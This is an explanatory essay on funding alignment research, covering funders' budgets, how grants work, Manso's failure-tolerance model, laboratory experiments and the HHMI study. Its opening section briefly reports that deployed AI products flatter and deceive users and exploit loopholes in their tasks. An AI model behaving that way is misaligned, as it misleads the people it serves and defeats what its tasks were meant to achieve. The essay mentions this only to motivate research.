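# Designing public funding for alignment research that rewards risky exploration

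## What is alignment research, and why does the public pay for work that may fail?

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend, even when no one is checking. It is needed because developers train a model to raise its score on a chosen objective, rather than writing its behaviour rule by rule, and the behaviour that results sometimes surprises them. *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, the 2026 research agenda of Schmidt Sciences, a foundation funded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, distinguishes two causes of unintended behaviour. The objective may not capture what people wanted, or several behaviours may earn the same score in training and the model may learn one that goes wrong when conditions change. Products already on the market flatter their users, deceive them and exploit loopholes in the tasks they receive.

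Much of the public money for this work comes through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the field into work on preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and work on building systems that do not try.

Two projects from UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* illustrate the range. In an empirical project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford study optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can predict which of many possible solutions a training run will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so a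 researcher could in principle calculate beforehand how likely each kind of outcome is. The Stanford team will run it at meaningful scale to see whether it performs well, then test whether the added predictability helps researchers steer training towards aligned solutions.

The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT lead a theoretical project that models how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs follow. Their field, mechanism design, studies how to write rules under which people with their own interests and private information still behave as the rule-writer hopes. The project also covers memory. A firm cannot make an employee forget a conversation, but a developer can build an AI system that forgets, which is a way of shaping behaviour that the economics of human institutions never had to consider. The project will mainly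 produce a framework, not a trained model.

### Who pays now

AI companies do much of the work in-house, and outsiders know little about what they spend on it. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a rare figure in September 2026. Safety work used about 6% of the company's computing power for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July, and AI-driven research and development used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is thin evidence, since it covers one week at one company and relies on the company's own definition of safety. Anthropic published the figure because it wants the public to follow how labs divide their computing power, as it explains in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

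Philanthropists give more openly, and their giving has jumped. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people who seek or give grants, has estimates for the other large donors.

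| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | $1bn |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m |

These figures are best guesses. The 2026 figure for Longview doubles half a year's growth in its running total, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. The totals also include a lot of spending on things other than alignment research, such as training programmes and policy work. Still, the order of magnitude is probably right, at well over a billion dollars in a year, up from roughly half a billion the year before.

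Government funding is small by comparison. The Alignment Project, the grant fund that AISI leads, has £27 million (about $36 million), of which £5.6 million came from OpenAI. Canada's contribution pays for four projects at up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Government funding for alignment is also small by the standards of public science. The US National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, had a budget of around $45 billion in 2022 (Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser, 2024, *Designing Scientific Grants*).

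### Why not leave it to the companies?

The standard argument for funding science with taxes goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1962, and Carnehl and colleagues restate it. Research is expensive and its outcome is uncertain, but anyone can copy the resulting knowledge at almost no cost, and a discovery helps other researchers who never pay the discoverer. A firm that bears the whole cost and collects a fraction of the benefit will do too little research. Economists call such knowledge a public good. A method for keeping AI systems honest fits the description well, since every developer could use it and everybody gains if they do.

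The fit is looser for alignment work that improves a product now. A model that follows instructions sells better than one that doesn't, and the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* presents trust as one of the largest barriers to AI adoption. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons to fund a lot of alignment research. They have less reason to fund work that will only be useful years from now, on systems nobody has built yet, or work that fits no company's product plan. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that labs are well placed for research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, but concedes that they often have no advantage in conceptual, theoretical and blue-sky work.

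In a model by Aghion and colleagues that Carnehl and colleagues discuss, scientists accept lower salaries in return for the freedom to choose their questions, so it is efficient to leave early, uncertain research to them even if some work on other topics.

Another reason for public funding is that some findings would count against a company's own products. A researcher on a public grant can report that a popular model fails a test without costing an employer any sales. Companies' incentive to withhold such findings is hard to measure, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) at least shows who controls the evidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to the company and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic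 said the material could speed up other developers, which is a worry about competition and does not imply that anyone buried a bad result. Competition does put pressure on safety spending, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's stock-market prospectus, concludes that Anthropic plays down its willingness to bear real costs for safety and tells investors it will lose to rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI. This is one reading, by a critic who takes the dangers of AI very seriously.

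Donors already pay far more for alignment research than governments do. One reason to add public money is that much of the donors' money for checking AI companies would rise and fall with the price of those companies. In March 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI, pledged $1 billion in grants over a year across all its causes, as Beaty (2026) reported in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies list their shares, as The Next Web reported in *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*,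 suspects that established donors such as Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, are already heavily exposed to AI company prices. A commenter on Chen's draft thought this might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less in a world where AI had crashed. That may be right, but the technology could still be dangerous after a slump in share prices.

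The better objection to more public money is that money may not be the scarce resource. Coefficient Giving says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them. If so, a government adds little by funding the same few laboratories and more by drawing in economists and mathematicians who have never worked on alignment. There seems to be interest, since the Alignment Project's first round attracted over 800 applications and led to 60 awards.

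### How a grant works

A grant is money that a funder gives for research without buying a specified result. The process usually starts with a call, in which the funder announces its topics, the sums on offer and who may apply. Researchers submit proposals that set out a question, a method, a team and a budget. In peer review, other researchers score the proposals and a panel ranks them. The funder then pays for as many as it can afford. Grant holders send in periodic reports, and when the grant ends, the funder decides whether to renew it by funding the same researcher or project again.

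One survey that Carnehl and colleagues cite found that astronomers spent an average of 116 hours on a grant application. The European Research Council (ERC), the EU's main funder of basic research, accepts around 10% of applications for its Advanced Grants. Together, these figures imply more than a thousand hours of proposal-writing per award, though this is only a rough illustration because they describe different people. For some of its other grants, the ERC also bars applicants rejected at an early stage from reapplying for two years. The rule is meant to give them time to write a stronger proposal, but it also gives applicants more to lose by submitting a long shot.

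Funders use peer review because applicants know the weak points of their own proposals better than they do. They use reporting and renewal because, after the award, they cannot easily see how hard researchers work or what they spend their time on. Since the grant contains no goal that a court could enforce, renewal has to supply much of the incentive. A researcher who knows that renewal will depend on two years of publications has a strong reason to pick a project that yields publications in two years.

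Some funders increase their control by choosing when to pay. With milestone payments, the funder releases money only when the researcher delivers an agreed result or report. A researcher can still write a report if an experiment fails, but a researcher who must promise a result will sensibly promise one that is nearly certain. With payment in arrears, the funder reimburses money already spent, so the researcher, or in practice the employer, has to cover the costs first. A small non-profit that spends £30,000 a month and claims every quarter has to find £90,000 before the first reimbursement arrives. A university could easily cover that, but a new organisation with an unorthodox idea and no reserves might not be able to accept the grant.

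### Four kinds of risk, and why novelty is not one of them

Research carries more than one kind of risk. The idea may be wrong. For example, Energy Conserving Descent may train models badly at scale, or may train them well and predictably without making anyone better able to steer them. The team may also lack the skill, staff or computing power to carry out the project, in which case we learn little about the idea from the failure.

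Researchers also risk being beaten to a result. Work by Hill and Stein, reviewed by Carnehl and colleagues, finds a large penalty for researchers who narrowly lose a race to publish, though they still get some of the credit. In structural biology, Hill and Stein also found that scientists finish the most promising projects faster and do them less well. AI may increase the risk of being beaten in empirical alignment work, where a doctoral student who plans to spend a year on a problem could now be competing with AI agents. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, in a demonstration Anthropic published in April 2026, nine AI agents working in parallel closed 97% of the performance gap on an open-ended safety problem, using about $18,000 of computing power, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week.

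Risky work can also hurt a researcher's career. Journals are biased against null results, meaning findings that an effect is absent, and hiring committees count papers and citations. A researcher who carefully tests a bad idea may therefore end up with nothing that hiring committees count, even though the test saves others from having to do it.

These risks fall on different people. If a rival publishes first, the researcher loses a lot, but the public loses little because the knowledge exists. If an idea is wrong, the funder can set that failure against the rest of its portfolio (all the projects it backs), while the researcher has one career and cannot spread the risk over sixty projects. The length of a grant, the reports it requires and the grounds for renewal largely determine how much a wrong idea harms the person who tried it.

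Novelty is separate from risk. A project is novel if nobody has done it before, and risky if it may well fail. Running a standard flattery test on a model released last week is new but almost sure to produce a paper. Fermat's Last Theorem was an old problem that might well have defeated Andrew Wiles, who proved it decades after a prize was offered in 1908. Alignment also has old problems that are risky to work on. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can find the truth. Researchers have discussed the method for years, yet Schmidt Sciences describes most work on it and related forms of oversight as theoretical so far, and nobody knows whether it would work with systems far more capable than the judge. A funder that wants risky projects but asks reviewers to score novelty may end up with many safe projects on new topics.

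### Why expect most of it to fail?

No one has measured a failure rate for alignment research. The expectation that most approaches will fail is an inference from what funders and researchers say about the field. Schmidt Sciences calls current techniques insufficient because they often improve behaviour only in situations that resemble the training data. The UK government thinks today's methods will probably not be enough for more capable systems. OpenAI says nobody yet knows which approaches will last, and it wants outsiders to pursue ideas that would matter if the dominant methods stop working. None of them says that most projects will fail, but the inference is fairly natural when so many rival approaches are competing and funders cannot tell which will succeed.

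*A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026, finds that a few merged into the mainstream while others faded, and that funding often came years before or after research attention. But a direction's fading is weak evidence that its idea was wrong, because its funding can end or its best people can leave for a company before anyone has properly tested the idea.

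An alignment method that works on this year's model may fail on next year's, so a project can succeed by every ordinary measure and still not produce a method that lasts. Medicine mostly lacks this problem because human bodies change slowly, so a drug that works in a good trial will usually keep working.

Funding projects that will probably fail can make sense because one success is useful to everyone, and many attempts can make at least one success likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of sixty projects has a 5% chance of producing a method that lasts. If their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. That result depends heavily on independence. Projects that share an assumption, such as that future models will keep writing out their reasoning in words people can read, will all fail if it is wrong.

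## Why would tolerating failure lead researchers to explore?

A funder can back many projects that are unlikely to succeed only if researchers are willing to take them on, and a researcher with one career and a renewal decision in two years has good reason to refuse. One remedy is failure tolerance, a funder's commitment not to cut off or penalise a researcher for poor early results. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses a small mathematical model to show that tolerating failure can be the cheapest way to get people to try something new. The paper is mainly about company managers, but much of its reasoning carries over to grants.

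### Why try a method that will probably do worse?

In the model, a researcher works for two periods, and each period ends in success or failure. One method is established, and everyone knows its chance of success, p₁. The other is new, and nobody knows its chance, p₂. Manso calls repeating the established method exploitation and trying the new one exploration. The established method teaches the researcher nothing, but each trial of the new one changes the estimate of p₂. Manso assumes that

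E[p₂] < p₁ < E[p₂ after a success],

where E means the researcher's best estimate. At first the new method looks worse than the old one, but a single success would make it look better.

Suppose p₁ is 0.5, and that half of all untried methods succeed 80% of the time while the other half never work. Nobody can tell them apart beforehand, so a first try has a 0.4 chance of success. A success proves that the method is one of the good ones, so its estimated chance of success rises to 0.8. After a failure the estimate falls to about 0.13, and the researcher should go back to the old method.

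Using the established method twice yields 1.00 expected successes. Exploring yields 0.4 in the first period. In the second it yields 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the cases where the new method worked, plus 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 from the cases where it failed and the researcher went back. The total is 1.02, slightly more than from the established method. Exploring is better only because the researcher can go back, since using the new method in both periods would yield only 0.8 expected successes.

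Manso's general condition for exploring to pay is

E[p₂] ≥ p₁ − p₁(q − p₁) / (1 + q − p₁),

where q is the estimate after a success. In the example the right-hand side is about 0.385. A researcher should therefore accept a first-period chance up to 0.115 below that of the established method, as the price of finding out whether the new one is any good.

With more time, the information is worth more. Over three periods, exploring yields 0.4 + 0.4 × 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.64 expected successes, against 1.50 for the established method. The lowest first-period chance worth accepting falls to about 0.31 over three periods and 0.23 over five. (Fast AI progress pulls the other way if it shortens the time for which a result stays useful, a problem for a later section.)

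If the funder looks only at the first period, a researcher who wants to look good picks the established method, because it has a 0.5 chance of success by then and the new one has 0.4. Over three periods, that choice loses 0.14 expected successes, almost a tenth of what the established method would deliver.

### What a whole field gains

Trying a new method has a much larger expected benefit when other people can use the result. Suppose the same researcher is in a team of ten, where one person tries the new method in the first period and everyone adopts it in the second if it worked. The trial lowers the team's expected successes by 0.1 in the first period, but it has a 0.4 chance of raising each of the ten people's expected successes by 0.3 in the second, an expected gain of 1.2. The team should even try a new method whose first trial has a 0.125 chance of success, which in this example means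 that only about one in six untried methods is good. A researcher working alone over the same two periods should refuse anything below 0.385.

Alignment research has this structure if a working method would be useful to every developer. A public funder is in the team's position, so it should fund projects at odds that a single laboratory would sensibly turn down. Manso credits the economist Richard Nelson with the point that Kenneth Arrow's argument that firms do too little research also applies to exploration. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (2025) describes players who work on the same problem and likewise experiment too little. But when only the experimenter sees the outcome, a player may keep experimenting partly to persuade the others that earlier trials went well, hoping to learn from the work they then do.

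The tenfold gain also assumes that the other nine learn the results, so a funder that pays for exploration on these grounds should pay for publishing them, including the bad ones.

### Paying someone you cannot watch

So far the researcher and the funder have wanted the same thing. Manso then lets the researcher shirk in any period, which takes no effort but succeeds less often than either method. The funder sees successes and failures but not what the researcher did, and cannot pay a negative wage. The funder must find the cheapest payments that make exploring more attractive than shirking or using the established method.

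The solution is to pay for outcomes that are more likely if the researcher explored. Early success is less likely with the new method (40%) than with the established one (50%), so a bonus for it would mostly reward playing safe, and Manso's best contract pays nothing for it. Two successes in a row are better evidence of exploration, because an explorer achieves them 32% of the time and someone using the established method twice only 25% of the time. The funder should therefore wait and pay well for success that lasts. It should also pay for a success that follows an early failure, since otherwise a researcher whose new method had failed would have no reason to keep working.

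Early failure is some evidence of exploration, because it happens 60% of the time with the new method and 50% with the old. In this example, two successes are stronger evidence (1.28 times as likely under exploration, against 1.2 times for an early failure), so the best contract tolerates early failure without rewarding it. If the new method's first chance of success were 0.3, which a team of three should still accept, early failure would be the stronger evidence. It would be 1.4 times as likely under exploration, while two successes would be slightly less likely than with the old method. The best contract might then pay for early failure, with a large reward for later success to stop researchers from failing by doing nothing.

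Under these contracts, a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns more than one who succeeds and then fails. For very long shots, which Manso calls radical exploration, even a researcher who fails twice can earn more than one who succeeds and then fails.

All of this depends on the researcher believing that the second-period payment will come. Manso finds that a series of short-term contracts works as well as a long-term one for the established method. For exploration, short-term contracts always cost more, and they cannot work if the new method takes much more effort. A one-period contract that rewards success leads the researcher to use the established method, while one that rewards failure leads them to do no work.

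Feedback matters for a similar reason. A funder that can judge a first-period result better than the researcher can should share its judgment if it wants exploration, because the researcher needs to know whether to continue or return to the established method. In the worked example, an explorer without that feedback can do no better than return to the established method whatever the result, which yields 0.9 expected successes, fewer than never exploring. If the funder wants routine work, it should withhold its judgment, because the researcher will do the same thing anyway and effort is cheaper to motivate without feedback.

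Here the funder tolerates the researcher's failure but doesn't keep supporting the failed idea, since the best plan is to drop the new method as soon as it fails. A funder can end projects quickly and still be generous to the people working on them, provided that they can move to other work without losing their funding.

### Does the threat of stopping help?

The threat of losing funding discourages shirking, because someone who shirks is likely to fail. It also discourages exploring, because an explorer is more likely to fail than someone using the established method. Manso finds that the right balance depends on how much more effort the new method takes. If it takes little extra effort, the main temptation is to shirk, and the funder should terminate more often than would look efficient after the fact. If it takes a lot, the main temptation is to play safe, and the funder should commit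 to keeping some researchers whom it would later prefer to drop. Academic tenure, which Manso lists alongside debtor-friendly bankruptcy laws in *Incentives for Innovation*, is a commitment of this kind.

Nobody seems to have measured whether alignment researchers are more tempted to idle or to retreat to safe work. People who won an award in a competition with more than 800 applicants probably do not sit idle. They may well spend the grant's time on something else, such as an older project that is closer to publication, and a funder would have almost as much trouble noticing this as noticing idleness. The retreat to safe work looks like the bigger danger, though that is a judgement about academics in general.

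The best argument against tolerating failure is that it limits what a funder can start. A budget of sixty project-years can start twenty projects if each is guaranteed three years, or thirty if the funder stops the weaker half after one year. In *Innovation and the Financial Guillotine*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf study this problem among competing investors. Investors who promise not to pull out have to charge for that promise, and the most experimental projects cannot afford the charge. Competition for entrepreneurs may lead every investor to offer tolerant terms, leaving the most radical ideas unfunded. This applies less directly to a public funder, which does not need a financial return. But its budget is still fixed, and promising never to stop a project may make it cautious about what it starts.

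Patience also makes sense only for a limited time. *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) models a project that may be impossible, run by a researcher who knows their own ability better than the funder does. Each period of work without success makes the project look worse, so at some point it should be abandoned. Until then, the reward for success has to rise to offset the researcher's growing pessimism. The funder's best contracts usually stop less able researchers too early, because offering them more generous terms would mean overpaying the more able ones.

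### The lemonade experiment

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Florian Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the main prediction in a laboratory at Harvard Business School. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for twenty periods, choosing its location, price, colour and recipe. In a letter, the previous manager recommended a decent strategy in the business district and mentioned that he had never tried other locations. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and price, so people who moved there usually had to lose money for a while before they found the right combination.

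The researchers assigned people at random to different pay schemes. One group received a fixed wage, another received half of all its profits, and a third received half of its profits from the last ten periods only, so early losses did not reduce its pay. Two more groups had the third scheme but were told that the experiment would end halfway if their early profits fell below 800 francs, the laboratory's currency. One of these groups would receive 250 francs as compensation if that happened.

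| Pay scheme | People | Early choices outside the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of later profits only | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Later profits, with threat of termination | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Later profits, with threat and compensation | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The tolerant scheme also produced the highest average profit per period, at 111 francs, compared with 102 for the fixed wage and 96 for ordinary profit-sharing. People on a fixed wage were free to explore, but many did so carelessly. Only 55% kept careful notes of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those paid according to their later profits. Tolerating failure without rewarding later success therefore led to some exploration but less learning. Under ordinary profit-sharing, the people who disliked risk most were the least likely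 to find the school.

The termination results need more caution. The final column leaves out the people whose experiment ended early, 13 in one group and 21 in the other. When Ederer and Manso looked at everyone's choice at the halfway point, the threat still did harm, but the benefit of compensation was no longer statistically significant. People could also reach the 800-franc threshold without exploring, and Ederer and Manso say the harm from termination depends on this. A threshold that only explorers could reach might have had the opposite effect.

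A second experiment follows the model more closely. Thirty people chose between a mountain with a known 50% chance of gold and one that was either rich or worthless, under each of two pay schemes in turn. The tolerant scheme based pay only on the second period, while ordinary performance pay counted both. When the unknown mountain had a 35% chance of being rich, 24 of the 30 tried it first under the tolerant scheme and 9 did under ordinary performance pay. When the chance was 5%, hardly anyone tried it under either scheme, and 17 people on the tolerant scheme stayed at home for the first period. With so little chance of a rich mountain, tolerating failure would have reduced the employer's earnings to about 59, compared with 76 under ordinary performance pay.

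These sessions lasted about an hour, and participants earned a few dozen dollars and saw a clear profit figure after every decision. The results show that Manso's mechanism works on real people under good conditions, but they can't show that it works over a five-year grant. The best test of that is a study of life scientists, discussed in the next section.

### Where grants differ from the model

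Unlike the funder in Manso's model, a grant funder has read a proposal and knows which method the researcher plans to use. Manso notes that a funder with even a rough signal of what someone is doing should pay partly for that and partly for results. A grant already pays for the attempt, but the funder cannot easily see whether the researcher is making it in earnest or how it is going.

That second gap is serious because the researcher usually sees the evidence first. Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, models a scientist who may privately get an encouraging result, such as a promising microscope reading, long before any success the funder could verify. A scientist who expects to succeed needs less incentive, so the funder would like to lower the bonus after good news, which gives the scientist a reason to hide it. Li shows that the funder does best by setting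 payments in advance by date, regardless of what the scientist reports. Li compares this with the US National Institutes of Health, which uses annual reports to decide whether funding continues but generally sets each year's amount at the outset.

Li's scientist earns money only by succeeding, and so gains little by continuing a project that looks unlikely to succeed. A grant holder draws a salary until the grant ends, and so has a reason to hide bad news, at least if the funder would respond by stopping payment. This is another argument for letting researchers keep their funding when they report a failure and propose something else.

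Even an honest report may be hard to interpret. When an attempt to make a model reliably truthful fails, the method may be wrong, or the problem may be so hard that a good method needs more time. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) finds that under this uncertainty the best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones, whereas a solver who knows the difficulty never goes back. A funder should therefore be slow to treat an abandoned approach as refuted, and should want a good record of how far researchers took it.

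Wu also disagrees with Manso about when to pay. Wu's researcher wants to work and succeed soon, but sticks with each approach for too long because starting a new one is costly. If the difficulty of the problem is known, the funder should offer the largest reward for early success, so that the researcher starts many approaches quickly. If the difficulty is uncertain, both sides grow more pessimistic over time, and the funder becomes willing to offer more later. In some cases the resulting contract does tolerate early failure, but Manso's advice to save the reward for later clearly doesn't hold in general. It suits researchers who would otherwise retreat to a safe method better than those who stick with a risky one for too long.

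The most obvious difference from Manso's model is that academics earn a salary rather than a payment for each success, and their incentives come from reputation and the next grant. Funders would therefore have to apply Manso's payment scheme through renewal decisions, by not counting a failed first project against the researcher and by following work that holds up with a longer or larger grant. *Reputation, Risk, and Visibility* (Lukyanov, 2025), a short theoretical paper, examines when concern for reputation makes experts cautious. In its model, caring about one's career does not automatically lead to caution. Caution can come from a record that keeps successes and loses failures, or from a career in which each gain in reputation brings less than the last.

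Journals can keep failures on the record by using Registered Reports, a format in which they accept a study before anyone knows the results. Lukyanov predicts that wider use of the format would lead researchers with strong reputations to choose more risky projects, and that a smaller share of those projects would succeed. A funder that adopted the idea should therefore expect a lower success rate and should not treat it as a sign that the policy had failed. Lukyanov proposes ways to test these predictions but reports no data.

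### When success is the problem

In Manso's model, an early success makes continued exploration easier to motivate because the method now looks better. *Motivating Innovation with Misspecified Contracts* (Mudekereza, 2026) describes a case where early success makes it harder. The researcher has a set of theories, supplied by the employer, about how the new method might work, and worries that all of them are wrong. A success that none of the theories made likely raises the estimated value of the method but also deepens this worry. If the worry grows enough, no contract can persuade the researcher to continue, however valuable the project has become. Mudekereza calls this a breakthrough trap. The paper's example is LK-99, a crystal that briefly looked like a room-temperature superconductor in 2023, until other scientists traced the effect to an impurity.

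The result depends on the researcher planning for the worst whenever the theories fit badly. Without that worry, the model behaves like Manso's and the trap disappears. With it, the model also limits how often people can innovate over the long run, and they must do routine work between bursts of innovation. Mudekereza suggests hiring people who are less unsettled by surprises, or handing the project to someone new after the breakthrough. Another suggestion is to make early evaluations vaguer by sometimes rating a failure as favourable, so that a good rating is less of a shock. That is hard to reconcile with Manso's case for prompt, accurate feedback, and a public body would struggle to defend it.

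Alignment researchers could easily find a change in training that makes an AI model behave well on every test for reasons nobody understands. The researcher in Mudekereza's model can only press on or return to routine work, and cannot stop to find out why the method worked. In alignment, that investigation may be more valuable than scaling up, because an AI model that behaves well for the wrong reason may stop doing so when conditions change. A funder could pay for the investigation directly by offering a modest extension to anyone who gets a good result they cannot explain.

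## Does patient funding produce more breakthroughs?

The lemonade sessions lasted an hour, but a scientist may need ten years to learn whether a risky project has worked. The best evidence on that longer scale comes from American biomedical research, where two large funders, the NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), have offered scientists very different terms. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009; final version in the *RAND Journal of Economics*, 2011) compared the two when HHMI, a private non-profit, was spending almost $700 million a year. The study influenced the NIH, which went on to fund several longer awards, according to *In Research, Time is as Important as Money*, an article on a Springer Nature site.

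### Two sets of terms

The NIH's main grant, the R01, pays for a project. Scientists plan their experiments years ahead, and reviewers often want substantial preliminary evidence before they approve them. HHMI instead appoints individual scientists, who can move money and effort away from unproductive lines of work.

| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What the funder chooses | A project | A person |
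| Usual length | Three years | Five years, typically renewed at least once |
| First review | Like any other | Lenient |
| If renewal fails | The money stops | Two more years of funding |
| Feedback | Critiques of varying quality | Detailed advice from leading scientists |

HHMI investigators publish an average of 29 papers in their first five years, but when they apply for renewal they may submit only the five they think matter most, with a short plan for the next term. They then defend their work in person before a panel of eminent scientists from outside HHMI. The review takes six weeks, compared with at least three months at the NIH.

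Azoulay and colleagues checked whether HHMI was as lenient as its investigators believed. At the end of the first term, 11 of 71 investigators (15.5%) lost their appointments, though that count may include some who resigned. At the end of the second term, 17 of the remaining 60 (28.3%) did. At the second review, each extra paper in the top 1% by citations raised an investigator's chance of staying by about five percentage points, and each extra paper of any kind raised it by about two. At the first review, neither had a detectable effect. HHMI therefore roughly followed Manso's theory, which recommends forgiving early failure and rewarding lasting success.

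### Why fund people instead of projects?

A short model in the study's appendix explains why the freedom to switch should matter. Its only change to Manso's set-up is that the researcher has personal tastes about which method to work on. Under project funding, the researcher has to stay with one method for both periods. With the numbers from the earlier example (a 0.5 chance of success for the established method and 0.4 for the new one), committing to the new method lowers expected successes by 0.1 in each period, so only a researcher who likes it enough to accept that loss will propose it. Under personal funding, the researcher can return to the established method after a failure. Exploring then yields a net gain of 0.02 expected successes, so even someone with no fondness for the new method will try it. Anyone who would explore on a project grant would also explore with personal funding.

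Real project grants are looser than this. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a geneticist at the University of Utah, asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and strongly advised him to drop the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells. He got the grant and put almost all his effort into the third project anyway. It worked, and in 1984 the reviewers renewed his grant and wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the technique. Azoulay and colleagues tell the story to show how much he risked, since by his own account the NIH would have ended his funding if he had lacked strong results by the deadline. The story also shows that a determined scientist can use a project grant like a personal one. According to Nintil, a blog about how science works, applicants have often done part of the proposed work before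 they apply, which leaves them some money and time for other ideas.

### Finding a fair comparison

The study follows the 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 and who did not later withdraw by choice. Azoulay and colleagues compared them with 393 winners of five prestigious prizes for young life scientists, because HHMI picks people who are already exceptional and a random group of NIH grant holders would have been a poor match. Juries much like HHMI's had chosen the prize winners, but the prizes were worth only around a third of a typical R01, so the winners still needed NIH grants to keep a laboratory going.

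The HHMI scientists were still ahead at the start. Before appointment, they had averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1% by citations, compared with 3.7 for the prize-winners.

To narrow the gap, Azoulay and colleagues first estimated how likely HHMI would have been to appoint each person, based on their most-cited papers as head of a laboratory, NIH funding, sex, degree, career age and type of laboratory. They dropped four HHMI investigators whose records were too good for any prize-winner to match, and 45 prize-winners whom HHMI would almost certainly have passed over, leaving 69 investigators and 348 prize-winners as controls. They then gave more weight to the controls who most resembled HHMI investigators, and compared how much each person's output changed after the appointment date. Comparing changes removes the effect of fixed traits such as talent or stamina. The weighting is meant to account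 for future HHMI investigators already speeding up before their appointment.

### More hits and more flops

The increases were largest among the most-cited papers. The table gives Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimate and a simpler one that compares changes in output without weighting the controls.

| Papers after appointment | Preferred estimate | Simpler estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +39% | +19% |
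| Top 25% by citations | +31% | +24% |
| Top 5% by citations | +55% | +34% |
| Top 1% by citations | +97% | +44% |

These figures are imprecise because they cover only 69 investigators. The standard error on the 97% figure is large enough that the true effect could be anything from an increase of about 23% to a tripling.

HHMI investigators also produced about 35% more flops, meaning papers that ranked lower by citations than anything the same scientist had published before appointment. Azoulay and colleagues put a lot of weight on this result, because a funder that merely picked the best scientists should not see them fail more often. But it is one of their more fragile results. The raw averages were almost identical, at 3.48 flops for HHMI investigators and 3.45 for the prize-winners, and the gap appears only after adjusting for career age, type of laboratory, past record and other factors.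 The number of papers in the bottom quarter of the whole field also rose, but the increase was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The investigators seem to have changed direction as well. The keywords on their later papers overlapped about 10% less with those on their earlier papers than the controls' did, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also about 2.7% newer, which is only around seven months on an average keyword age of 23 years. Nintil dismisses this effect as 0.027 years, but the estimate is a proportion, not a number of years.

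HHMI investigators pulled ahead of the controls in output only four to five years after appointment. For the first three years the two groups published at about the same rate, and the controls may even have been slightly ahead on top papers. A funder that judged the programme after three years would have concluded that it made no difference. Azoulay and colleagues interviewed eight current and former investigators, and some said they had waited until their first renewal before branching out.

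### Did the terms cause it?

HHMI may be good at spotting people who were about to do great work. Azoulay and colleagues reply that, after weighting, HHMI investigators and the comparison scientists were on similar paths before the HHMI appointments, and that their earlier work was equally novel. They concede that a jury of eminent scientists might still recognise future pioneers by signs that don't appear in publication records.

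The blog Nintil makes this objection most forcefully. The statistical model of who gets appointed explains only about 16% of the variation, and it leaves out candidates' plans, which HHMI's panels examine closely. The low figure would not be a problem if the rest were chance, but Nintil thinks it probably reflects the panels' good judgement. The blog compares the situation to picking fund managers on past returns. Some of those with good records have skill and others have been lucky, and the lucky ones do worse after the selection date. The prize-winners' count of top papers did decline after the appointment date, as this explanation would predict.

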